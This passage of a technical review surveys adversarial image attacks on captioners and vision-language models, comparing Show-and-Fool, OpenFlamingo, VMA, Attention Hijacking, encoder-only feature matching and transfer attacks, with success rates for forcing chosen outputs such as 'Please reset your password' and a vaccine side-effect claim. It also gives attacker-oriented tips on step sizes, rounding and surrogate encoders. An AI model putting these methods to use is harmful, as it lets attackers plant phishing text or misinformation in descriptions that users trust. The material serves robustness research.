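### The re-test of Show-and-Fool

Xu, Wu and colleagues ran Show-and-Fool on the same trained copy of Show and Tell that Chen and colleagues had attacked, but got much lower success rates than Chen's team had reported. In these tests, Xu and Wu's EM attack succeeded more often than Show-and-Fool, but their SVM attack did not.

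| Attack on complete captions | Success | Mean ℓ2 distortion, pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, summed logits | 52.26% | 1.520 |
| Show-and-Fool, margin loss | 65.86% | 1.742 |
| EM | 71.34% | 2.349 |
| SVM | 49.96% | 4.785 |

The main difference in procedure is that the re-test fixed the trade-off parameter λ at 1 for every image, which corresponds to holding c at 1. Chen and colleagues searched for c on each image, so they made up to five attempts on a difficult image, compared with one in the re-test.

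In Xu, Wu and colleagues' own tests on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the share of captions that EM forced fell from 99.26% with λ at 0.1 to 94.02% at 1, 41.26% at 10 and 1.18% at 100. Testing at a single value of λ can therefore make any of these attacks look weak, including their own.

They also set the confidence margin in Show-and-Fool's loss to 10,000, the default in the published code, whereas Chen and colleagues used 1 in their main experiments. With a margin that large, a word almost never stops contributing to the gradient. If nine words of a caption already lead comfortably and the tenth trails, the optimiser keeps widening the nine leads instead of concentrating on the tenth word.

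These two differences probably don't explain everything. The re-test's distortions double when converted to the −1 to 1 scale that Chen and colleagues used, so the average distortion with the margin loss was about 3.5 in the re-test and 2.2 in the original. The comparison is rough because the original average covers only successful attacks. Still, the re-test changed the pictures more and succeeded less often, which one would not expect if a strict distortion penalty were the only problem.

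Xu, Wu and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues' derivation treats the softmax normaliser as a constant. They are right that it isn't one, and this can matter. If a perturbation raises the target word's logit from 5 to 7 and its rival's from 6 to 9, a loss that simply adds up the target logits improves, even though the target word now trails its rival by 2 instead of 1.

The objection doesn't apply to the results that Chen and colleagues reported, though. Their log-probability loss keeps the normaliser, and their margin loss compares two words at the same position, so the normaliser cancels out. The summed-logits loss, which scored 52.26% in the re-test, was a step in their derivation, and they gave no success rate for it.

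The EM result is also less of a contrast than the table suggests. A complete caption has no missing words to infer, so EM reduces to maximising log p(target) − λ‖δ‖₂², which is Show-and-Fool's log-probability loss with c = 1/λ. The method that did best in the re-test therefore used essentially the same objective that had reached 95.4% in the original experiment, where Chen and colleagues searched for c. Xu, Wu and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't clearly show which method is better.

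The re-test does show how much these numbers depend on the particular trained copy of a model. EM forced 71.34% of captions on Chen and colleagues' copy of Show and Tell and 44.04% on the copy that Xu, Wu and colleagues had trained, even though λ was stricter in the first case. The attack code also differed somewhat between the two runs, but a difference of 27 percentage points within one architecture is a reason to be careful about comparing architectures using only one trained copy of each.

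### Passive sentences and relative clauses

Chen and colleagues predicted that captioners could not produce kinds of sentence missing from their training captions, such as passives. Xu, Wu and colleagues tried two such targets in a small test with EM, one in the passive voice and one with a relative clause, such as "who is riding a horse" in a description of a man.

Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive sentence. Show and Tell and SCST produced only active ones, and none of the three produced the relative clause. This agrees with the prediction, but the paper shows just one example of each form and gives no success rates. A failure could also come from the optimiser rather than a limit of the model, since EM failed on more than half of the ordinary captions on Show and Tell.

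A perturbation can evidently also make these captioners produce sentences unlike those they learned. When Xu, Wu and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the captions in their two examples were ungrammatical. Planting an instruction such as "Please reset your password" would require making the captioner produce one particular unusual sentence, which seems to be much harder.

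### Removing or replacing one word

An attacker may instead want to leave most of the caption alone. A reader has little reason to suspect a caption that correctly describes a street but leaves out the approaching car. A removal attack therefore has to remove the word and keep the rest of the description accurate. If accuracy weren't required, an attack could succeed by turning the caption into nonsense.

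*Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) introduced Show, Mask, and Tell, a method for removing chosen words from a caption. It trains a network to generate the perturbation, using a loss with three parts that penalise the unwanted word, preserve the caption's accuracy and filter the noise. On two captioners, it removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4% for the remaining content. These are separate averages, so they don't show what share of captions met both requirements.

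A later paper, *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024), combines the two in its success measure, which checks whether the target object has disappeared from the caption and whether the other objects are still there. The measure first looks for the words themselves. If that is inconclusive, it compares word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for words with related meanings. This comparison is useful because a caption that changes "dog" to "puppy" has not hidden the dog. According to the paper, the measure still misjudges a removal in rare cases.

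Replacing one word while keeping all the others is a strict target, because a perturbation that makes a photograph of a stop sign resemble one of a dog would probably change the rest of the caption too. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* attempted to change only the second word of a caption, to "dog" or "bird", on a captioner with a convolutional rather than recurrent decoder.

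The attack changes the picture's colours or texture rather than adding faint noise. One version removes the colours and has a colourisation network recolour the picture. The network takes hints about which colours belong where, and the attack adjusts these hints until the recoloured picture yields the desired caption. The other version adds texture from a picture of the target object, chosen because its features are close to those of the original picture. Both versions use a loss that sums the error over all the words of the caption, and both stop when the captioner produces the target caption consistently from one step to the next.

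Such changes far exceed the usual budgets. In the same paper's attacks on image classifiers, one setting of the colour attack changed the most affected pixel value by an average of about 0.45 of the full scale, or roughly 114/255. People who saw the altered and original pictures side by side for three seconds picked the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An attack can evidently avoid suspicion without keeping ε small. For captions, however, the paper gives only examples, so how often a single word can be replaced without disturbing its neighbours is unknown.

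## How is an exact sentence forced from a Flamingo-style model?

A CNN-RNN captioner learns to write only from captions, so the sentences an attacker can force from it mostly resemble captions. In a Flamingo-style model, the decoder is a large language model that learned from general text before it was connected to images, which makes an instruction such as "Please reset your password" a realistic target. Schlarmann and Hein tested this in 2023 on OpenFlamingo-9B, then the strongest OpenFlamingo model.

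### What changed in the model

OpenFlamingo-9B has about nine billion parameters. Its image encoder is a version of CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text. Its language model is MPT-7B. Cross-attention layers inside the language model connect it to the image encoder.

When the model predicts the next word, each of these layers computes a query vector from the text so far, and a key and a value from every image feature. The layer scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If two features score 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A perturbation can change the keys, which affect each feature's weight, and the values, which are what each feature contributes to the average.

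The model does this for every word, so the gradient has a direct path from each target word to the pixels, as in Show-Attend-and-Tell.

The more important change for an attacker is that the decoder, MPT-7B, can write almost any string, because it builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training also makes "password" a likely next word after "Please reset your", so the perturbation probably has to change the model's predictions most at the start of the sentence, where the model would otherwise begin an ordinary description.

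Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack produced some very unusual captions. The model captioned a photograph of Japanese food as "Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration" and a plane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl".

### The attack on OpenFlamingo

The attacker may be able to alter only the query image, which is the one the user wants described, or the example images in the prompt as well, so Schlarmann and Hein give each kind its own perturbation and budget. They minimise

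−Σₜ log p(ŷₜ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁, z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c), with ‖δ_q‖∞ ≤ ε_q and ‖δ_c‖∞ ≤ ε_c

where ŷ is the target sentence, z is the text of the prompt, q is the query image and c stands for the example images. Setting ε_c to 0 leaves the examples unaltered. This is essentially Show-and-Fool's log-probability loss, with a fixed budget in place of the distortion penalty.

The attack uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and goes back to the best image found so far. The user only has to choose the number of steps. Schlarmann and Hein changed the initial step size from 2ε to ε because this made the attack stronger. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 120 can move to 116 or 124 in the first step, and the later, smaller steps can move it to a value in between.

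OpenFlamingo sometimes finishes a caption, repeats the prompt "Output:" and keeps generating text, so Schlarmann and Hein discard everything from that prompt on. The attack succeeds if the text before it contains the target.

### Results by target and budget

They attacked COCO images with two target sentences, using 500 APGD steps each time. With examples, the prompt contained four example images.

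| Target | Budget | No example images | Four examples, unaltered | Four examples, also altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00% | 4.3% | 23.20% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80% | 89.3% | 100% |

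At a perturbation of 4/255, which is still hardly visible, the model produced the password sentence for every image. A captioner built on a large language model can therefore be made to output sentences unlike the training captions. Chen and colleagues had considered such targets infeasible, which may have been true for Show and Tell.

Schlarmann and Hein attribute the attack's lower success with the vaccination sentence to length, since that sentence has eight words and the password sentence has four. This is plausible, but two sentences aren't enough to establish it, because they also differ in subject and in how readily the language model would produce them without an attack.

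The BLEU-4 scores, which here run from 0 to 100, roughly indicate how close the failed outputs were to the target sentence. For the vaccination sentence with no example images, BLEU-4 was 10.04 at 1/255 and 89.55 at 4/255. If every success scored 100 and the figures are averages over captions, the failures averaged about 6 at 1/255 and 35 at 4/255. Most failures at 1/255 therefore had little in common with the target, while many at 4/255 probably contained part of it.

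### What the example images add

Unaltered example images did not protect the model against the attack. At 1/255 they left both success rates almost unchanged, and at 4/255 the attack produced the vaccination sentence slightly more often with them than without. The prompt without example images still contains captions for imaginary ones, so this comparison mainly tests the effect of adding real images.

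Altering the examples as well raised success at 1/255 from 53.20% to 86.00% for the password sentence and from 4.3% to 23.20% for the vaccination sentence. With five images instead of one, the attacker has five times as many pixel values to change, without having to change any image more visibly. The experiment doesn't test altering only the examples, which would show how much effect they have on their own.

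An attacker would rarely have this much control, because the operator normally chooses the examples and the attack optimises all five perturbations together for one specific query image. The results with unaltered examples are the relevant ones for an honest user who receives a single altered picture.

### Why the number of steps matters

Schlarmann and Hein also varied the number of APGD steps, using 100 COCO images, a budget of 1/255 and no example images.

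| APGD steps | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 500 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 83% |

They don't say which target they used, but 56% at 500 steps is close to the 51.66% for the password sentence in the main experiment.

The attack had a 0% success rate after 10 steps, but with more steps it succeeded on at least 83% of the same images.

Part of the reason is that exact match doesn't measure partial progress. Suppose that after 100 steps "Please", "reset" and "your" all rank first at their positions, and "password" ranks a close second at its own. The loss has fallen a long way, but the attack still counts as a failure. An untargeted attack has no such threshold, and ten steps lowered the CIDEr score to 38.57, from 73.88 after one step. A targeted test can therefore need far more steps than an untargeted one.

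The main experiment's results are probably underestimates for the same reason. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps because their compute was limited. They found that 5,000 steps made the attack with the vaccination sentence more effective at 1/255 too, but they give no success rate for it. The 4.00% is therefore weak evidence that OpenFlamingo resists longer sentences at 1/255.

### How much of the perturbation is needed

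In another test, Schlarmann and Hein took finished perturbations for the password sentence, set the smallest pixel changes to zero, and checked whether the rest still forced the caption. At 4/255, the attack remained strong with only the largest 60% of the changes. At 1/255, it needed more of them.

This matters because saving the altered picture rounds every value to a whole step. With a budget of 1/255, a stored value can only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. Rounding also enlarges some of the other changes, so it isn't equivalent to zeroing the smallest ones. Still, the result suggests that an attacker working at 1/255 should check that the attack survives in the saved file, and that rounding is less of a risk at 4/255.

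### Exact sentences on later open models

OpenFlamingo-9B is a 2023 model. Many later open models, like LLaVA, do without these cross-attention layers.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with 10,000 APGD steps, using 25 COCO images and three target captions for each. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, success approached 100% at perturbation budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255, though versions with hardened encoders resisted better. They made only 75 attempts at each budget, and LLaVA-1.5 also dates from 2023, but the result gives no sign that the newer design is harder to attack.

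Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, had less luck with plain PGD, which failed to force their target outputs from LLaVA. They blamed local optima and the projection step, which makes the gradient discontinuous. Their alternative, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), uses the Adam optimiser and removes the need for projection by writing each pixel value as

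lower limit + σ(w) × (upper limit − lower limit)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number w into one between 0 and 1. A value of 120 with a budget of 4/255 has limits of 116 and 124. Setting w to 0 gives 120, setting it to 2 gives about 123, and no w goes past 124. Show-and-Fool used tanh in a similar way to keep pixels valid, and VMA extends the idea to the budget.

In tests with ten images, ten target outputs and five prompts, some of which were plain requests for a caption, VMA's average success was 94.4% on LLaVA and between 89% and 90% on Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. GPT-4o judged whether the target had manipulated each response, so these figures don't measure exact match. The published examples include exact sentences, such as "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together" for a photograph of someone cooking pasta. The paper doesn't state the budget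 for this test. It describes VMA as the first attack to control each output token precisely, although Schlarmann and Hein had forced whole sentences two years earlier.

The step size and the number of steps are more likely causes of PGD's failure on LLaVA than projection. Projection is an unlikely cause because APGD also projects, and Malik and colleagues' attack almost always succeeded with it. A later experiment by a different group supports the explanation based on step size and number of steps. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that PGD's loss fell normally at first but began to swing up and down after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack then alternated between success and failure. If the best change to a pixel value is 2.4 and every move has size 1, the value keeps jumping past the best point, and the same happens to many thousands of values at once.

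Their own attack, also called Attention Hijacking, reduces the step size tenfold every 100 steps. It also adds a term to the loss that makes the model attend more to the image than to the user's question. They compared it with PGD and VMA at 16/255, using 300 steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the response matched the target character for character. The table gives success rates on two sets of 100 image-question pairs, VLGuard first and VQAv2 second, averaged over five targets.

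| Model | PGD | VMA | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% / 66.0% | 98.8% / 92.0% | 98.0% / 93.0% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 92.8% / 92.0% | 94.4% / 44.6% | 97.8% / 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8% / 38.0% | 85.6% / 31.0% | 88.0% / 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.4% / 98.2% | 98.0% / 94.0% | 98.0% / 98.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL looks far more robust than DeepSeek-VL when tested only with PGD. Attention Hijacking removes most of that difference at the same budget, so PGD mostly failed on Qwen2.5-VL because it missed perturbations that exist. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran all three attacks themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully, but the conclusion about Qwen2.5-VL would still hold because it only requires one attack to succeed.

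The attention term is meant to keep the attack working when the question changes. It seems to matter little when the user asks the same question the attacker used in the search. In a test on InternVL-2.5, removing the term left the success rate at 100%, while removing the shrinking step size lowered it to 90%.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for OpenFlamingo, because the attacker optimised the image together with a question rather than a generic prompt, and most tests used a large budget. A separate test on InternVL-2.5 included a budget of 4/255, at which Attention Hijacking forced "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." in 92% of cases. That is between OpenFlamingo's 83.80% and 100% at the same budget, and the InternVL-2.5 test used a stricter criterion and fewer steps. A polite refusal may be an easy target, though, because models of this kind already produce similar sentences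 when they decline a request.

The same paper includes a better test of target length than the two OpenFlamingo sentences. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked InternVL-2.5 with targets of 20 to 100 unrelated words, taken from a list that begins "apple chair river happy walk". With the original question, success stayed above 90% for targets of up to 60 words and then declined. If the words succeeded or failed independently, 90% over 60 words would require each word to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Longer targets are harder, as Wang, Wang and colleagues also found with VMA, but at 16/255 an attacker can still force several sentences of false text. The target also doesn't have to be text that the language model would otherwise be likely to produce.

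Evidence on newer models is about meaning rather than exact wording. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) compares three attacks on Qwen3-VL, including end-to-end PGD, at budgets of up to 4/255. Its strict criterion requires the model to name the attacker's chosen object as the main one in the picture and confirm this when asked. An attack can meet that criterion without controlling the exact wording, so the experiment doesn't test whether Qwen3-VL would produce "Please reset your password" word for word.

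## Is it enough to attack the image encoder?

An end-to-end attack on a modern model has to compute gradients through a language model with billions of parameters. Attacking only the image encoder, and letting the decoder describe whatever features it receives, would take less computation. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest version of this attack, which treats the encoder as an image classifier and changes its label.

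Show and Tell's encoder, Inception-v3, was originally a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 labelled correctly and picked a random wrong label as the target for each. They ran two standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack and I-FGSM, which is closely related to PGD. Both made the classifier output the target label every time.

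Attacking only the image encoder usually failed to put the target in the caption. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or from the five levels of broader categories above it, so "food" counted for "broccoli". Even so, I-FGSM succeeded on only 34.5% of the photographs and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 22.4%. I-FGSM's mean ℓ2 distortion was 15.596, about seven times that of Show-and-Fool, which produced the exact target sentence 95.8% of the time.

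The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier attacks because Show and Tell was trained on COCO captions, which may seldom mention some of ImageNet's objects. Every target label shared at least one word with the captioner's vocabulary, but the captioner could still be unlikely to use that word.

### Why the label can change without the caption

A classifier's last layer computes each label's logit as a weighted sum of the features. The captioner's decoder receives the features themselves. Suppose the encoder has three features, for horse, dog and grass, with values 5, 4 and 6 for a photograph. If the logits for "horse" and "dog" equal the first two values, raising the dog feature to 5.1 changes the label to "dog". The decoder still receives strong horse and grass features, so it may well produce "A horse standing in a field".

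In Inception-v3, the last layer turns 2,048 features into about 1,000 logits, so the features can change in more than 1,000 independent ways without affecting any logit. These changes don't help an attack on the classifier, even if they affect the decoder.

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) measured how much of the original picture survives such an attack. They attacked Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then used Show and Tell to caption the attacked images. Three attacks on the label lowered the captioner's CIDEr score from 103.21 to between 47 and 49, so the captions still described a good deal of the original. Their own attack ignores the label and instead weakens above-average features and strengthens below-average ones at every layer. It lowered CIDEr to 4.90, close to the captioner's score of 2.84 on pure noise.

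The label attacks did move the features a long way. Just before the logits, the cosine distance between clean and attacked features (0 for the same direction, 1 for right angles) was 0.41 to 0.51 for label attacks on Inception-v3 and 0.55 for the feature attack. It evidently matters more which features change than how far they move overall.

### Matching the features of another picture

Disrupting the features makes a caption wrong but doesn't choose a new one. For that, the attacker can use a method from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, who altered images so that their internal features mimicked those of other natural images. The attacker picks a guide image g with the desired content and looks for the perturbation that solves

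minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ gives the features that the encoder passes on. This is feature matching. If the encoder is one like CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, the features of a sentence can take the place of φ(g).

Suppose the guide is a photograph of a dog indoors, with horse, dog and grass features of 0, 6 and 1. The original photograph's features are 5, 4 and 6, so its squared distance from the guide is 25 + 4 + 25 = 54. Raising the dog feature to 5.1 was enough to change the label, but it reduces the squared distance only to about 50.8. To get close to the guide, the attack also has to lower the horse and grass features.

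The gradient passes only through the encoder, so the attacker needs neither the decoder nor the user's prompt. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's encoder either can run the same calculation on a surrogate encoder.

However, the formula contains no text. Even with a perfect match, the captioner would give the same caption it gives the guide image, so the attacker can only choose a wording by finding an image that already produces it. To get "Please reset your password", the attacker would need a guide image that the model captions that way. Few photographs would work, and a model asked to describe a screenshot of the sentence would probably mention the screenshot too.

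In practice the match is imperfect, and the loss treats all remaining differences alike, whatever their effect on the caption. Suppose the guide image gives "laying" a logit of 5.1 and "sitting" a logit of 5.0. A tiny difference can then make "sitting" rank first. The caption keeps its meaning but fails exact match, whereas an end-to-end attack would keep optimizing until "laying" ranked first.

### Copying another photograph's caption

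In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) applied feature matching to CNN-RNN captioners. They trained a generative network to produce the perturbation from a fixed list of random numbers. A pretrained CNN without its classification layer extracts features from the altered image and the target image. The gradient of the difference between these features gives an improved perturbation, which the generator learns to reproduce. For each test, they took all the images of one class, such as dogs, and a single random target image from another class.

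They used two criteria. The stricter one requires the caption to be identical to the one that the same captioner gives the target image. The looser one requires a METEOR score above a threshold. METEOR measures how similar two sentences are and gives credit for synonyms. The lowest threshold, 0.15, is loose. For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", the caption "a dog that is laying down on ground" passes. The budgets in the table are converted from the −1 to 1 scale.

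| Approximate budget | Show and Tell, identical | Show and Tell, METEOR above 0.15 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, identical | Show-Attend-and-Tell, METEOR above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 31.9% | 71.3% | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| 13/255 | 47.7% | 79.2% | 49.7% | 82.3% |
| 26/255 | 55.6% | 84.6% | 57.2% | 88.4% |
| 38/255 | 64.1% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 95.3% |

Matching the features works far better than changing the label. At the largest budget, the feature-matching attack on Show and Tell produced an identical caption for 64.1% of images, nearly twice the rate at which I-FGSM got even a related word into the caption. (Aafaq and colleagues use 66.7% when comparing their attack with classifier attacks, but their detailed results give that figure for Show-Attend-and-Tell.)

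Aafaq and colleagues' attack still falls well short of Show-and-Fool, whose mean ℓ2 distortion was 2.213. It made Show and Tell produce exactly the target caption 31.9% of the time at a distortion of 1.76 and 47.7% at 2.95. The comparison is rough because the images and trained models differed, but both experiments used the captioner's own sentences as targets. These are stock phrases such as "A zebra standing in an enclosed area with fences", which probably helps an attack that cannot target individual words.

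The two captioners were about equally vulnerable to the encoder-only attack. Xu, Wu and colleagues' end-to-end attack had succeeded almost every time on Show-Attend-and-Tell but less than half the time on Show and Tell. They attributed the gap to the long path that gradients take through Show and Tell's decoder. The gap almost disappears when the attack sends no gradients through the decoder, which supports their explanation, as Aafaq and colleagues also argue.

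### Transformers in place of CNNs

Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, dropped the generative network, which they considered needlessly expensive, and optimised each picture directly. Their victim was ViT-GPT2, a captioner that joins a vision transformer (an encoder that processes an image as a grid of patches) to the language model GPT-2. They minimised

1 − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(g)) + 0.1 · ‖δ‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ < ε

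where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length: (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, although they aren't equal. The loss can therefore be small while the decoder receives features of a different strength from the guide's.

Lapid and Sipper attacked 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a captioning dataset, and measured the results with CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. With their smallest perturbation budget, 0.05, the targeted attack lowered the score from 0.261 to 0.161. The untargeted attack lowered it by about as much, from 0.273 to 0.166. These drops show that the captions stopped describing the original photographs, but they don't show whether the captions described the targets. Lapid and Sipper say the model often produced the exact target caption, but give examples instead of a rate.

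They also sent the altered images to a copy of ViT-GPT2 hosted on the Hugging Face platform and got the same captions as on their own machine. An attacker who knows which public encoder a service uses can therefore prepare the image without running the full captioner.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested feature matching on four more recent models. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with target photographs and ran 50 steps of I-FGSM to reduce the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for each pair. Each model then described the altered photograph in one sentence, and a judge model, Granite-4.0-micro, decided whether that sentence had the same main idea as the target's description.

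| Model | Budget 13/255 | Budget 26/255 | Budget 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15% | 47.12% | 45.91% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The targeted attack succeeded less than 50% of the time on every model, even though all but one of these budgets exceed the 16/255 that Schlarmann and Hein class as large and the criterion requires only similar meaning. Without a target, the encoder-only attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on every model. Pushing the features away from their original values is evidently much easier than moving them to chosen ones.

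Phi-3.5's 2% could be little more than the rate at which the judge calls unrelated descriptions similar. It doesn't show that the model resists targeted attacks in general, since the end-to-end attack VMA usually succeeded on Phi3, a related model. Quadrupling the budget made little difference for three of the four models, so something else probably limits the attack. Fifty steps may be too few to match the target's features, or matching them may not be enough to make the decoder describe the target. The paper doesn't report how close the features came to the target's, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

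### What leaving out the decoder saves

The image encoders in the four models hold between 1.6% and 18% of the total parameters. This share falls as the language model grows. Zini and colleagues report 0.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has the same encoder as the small version. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Granite-Vision, attacking only the encoder cut memory use from 44–47% of an 80-gigabyte graphics card to 13–16%. An encoder-only adversarial example for Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds, whereas Zini and colleagues' end-to-end attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

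The memory saving is convincing. The failed end-to-end run is only weak evidence that end-to-end attacks fail in general, because Attention Hijacking usually forced Qwen2.5-VL to output exact sentences where plain PGD mostly failed.

Including the decoder in an untargeted attack seems to make it much slower but little stronger. *VEAttack* (2025) compared an encoder attack on LLaVA-1.5 with one that also disrupts the language model's internal states. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the encoder attack reduced the caption score to 7.1 on COCO and 6.3 on Flickr30k, while the combined attack reduced it to 7.3 and 5.4, where a lower score means a stronger attack. On COCO, the encoder attack took 52 minutes and the combined attack took over three hours.

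The time saved by attacking only the encoder mattered less in 2017, when decoders were small enough for Show-and-Fool to run 1,000 steps through the whole captioner in under a minute.

### Meaning is easier to carry than wording

An attacker who wants a plausible false description, such as an ambulance in place of a tank, may not care about the exact sentence, so feature matching suits this goal well. Zini and colleagues show this example on Granite-Vision at 13/255. An end-to-end attack has the clear advantage when the target is a web address or phone number, because one wrong character makes it useless.

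*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) gives some indication of whether a chosen phrase survives when it has to pass through image features. Liu and Lao optimised an image end to end so that several models would produce the phrase. A second network then converted that image's CLIP features into a perturbation for ordinary photographs, with a budget of 16/255. The perturbation noticeably changed 66.4% of 6,615 responses, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the target, and two contained the phrase word for word. Since even the meaning was mostly lost, this is weak evidence about exact wording in particular. The second network was also not trained to preserve phrases, so a better one might preserve more.

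### The same features, different decoders

An encoder-only attack needs no access to the decoder, but its success can still depend on which decoder the model uses. Some properties of the decoder, such as the size of its memory, seem to matter little. Aafaq and colleagues built two simple captioners that differed only in whether the decoder's memory held 512 or 2,048 values. At the largest budget, the captioner with the smaller memory retained 13.1% of its clean CIDEr score, and the other retained 12.7%.

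A large language model may have more influence on the caption, because it strongly favours words that belong together. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce "A coconut." for 200 COCO photographs at 16/255. They optimised each perturbation first on the encoder and then through the whole model. The word "coconut" appeared in the caption for only 38 photographs.

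To find where the attack failed on the other photographs, Arokiaraj and colleagues estimated how highly the model ranked "coconut" among its 152,064 possible tokens at successive stages. Where the image features enter the language model, the attack had raised the word by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 for a sample of the resistant ones. At the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than without the attack for the susceptible photographs, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. The researchers conclude that the decoder amplifies the altered features in some cases and suppresses them in others.

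The evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and comes from one model and one target. The photographs were also sorted partly by how well the encoder stage of the attack had worked, so the encoder may explain more of the difference than the paper suggests.

Another of their results looks like a measurement error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, with or without the attack. If the calculation had included the picture, the rank should have varied at least a little between photographs. They take the constant rank as a fixed property of the model that the attack cannot change, but this is also unlikely because Attention Hijacking produced exact sentences on Qwen2.5-VL at the same budget.

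## Can captions be steered without access to the model?

Many captioners run as online services that return a caption and keep all their weights private, including the encoder's. The attacker can then craft an image using a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the service, or query the service repeatedly with slightly different images and learn from the captions which changes help.

A transfer attack may need only one query, but its success depends on how similar the surrogate and victim models are. Repeated queries measure the victim's responses directly, but they take time and money, and an operator might notice a long run of nearly identical pictures.

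### From one captioner to another

Chen and colleagues tested transfer with Show and Tell as the surrogate and Show-Attend-and-Tell as the victim. The two models are similar, since both use Inception-v3 as the encoder and were trained on COCO, although their encoders had different weights after training. The researchers tested the victim only on images that had already produced the exact target caption on the surrogate.

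They did not expect the victim model to repeat that caption word for word, because two captioners often describe the same unaltered photograph differently. They therefore treated 0.352, the BLEU-4 score between the two models' captions of unaltered photographs, as roughly the highest score a transferred attack could reach.

| Constant c | Confidence margin | Mean ℓ2 distortion | BLEU-4, victim's caption against the target | BLEU-4, victim's caption against its original caption |
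|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11.0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

In the first row, the victim's captions were still closer to the originals than to the targets. A larger confidence margin helps because a word that scores well above the alternatives on the surrogate can lose some of that lead on another model and still rank first. But the benefit soon levels off. Increasing the margin from 5 to 10 doubled the distortion and raised the score by only 0.005.

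Chen and colleagues describe the best score as close to the ceiling and conclude that most of the remaining gap comes from the mismatch between the models. "Close" is a little generous, since the best score, 0.245, is 70% of the ceiling, 0.352. Measuring from zero also overstates the attack's success, because unrelated captions share some phrases and so score above zero. If they score about 0.066, the attack covered 63% of the distance from there to the ceiling. The same calculation with METEOR gives 64%.

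The best transfer attack also distorted images about ten times as much as the white-box attack (21.8 versus 2.2). Spread evenly over Inception-v3's usual input, a distortion of 21.8 would change each pixel value by about 5 on a 255-step scale, which is still small.

The transfer result is an average similarity, so unlike the white-box 95.8% it doesn't show how many pictures succeeded.

### Two ways to give a surrogate the target

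*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies transfer attacks to captioners built on large language models. Its method, AttackVLM, matches features on surrogate models such as CLIP. The attacker starts with a target sentence and can use it in two ways.

- Image-to-text matching moves the altered picture's features towards the features of the sentence.
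- Image-to-image matching first has an image generator draw the sentence, then moves the altered picture's features towards those of the drawing. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find a suitable guide photograph.

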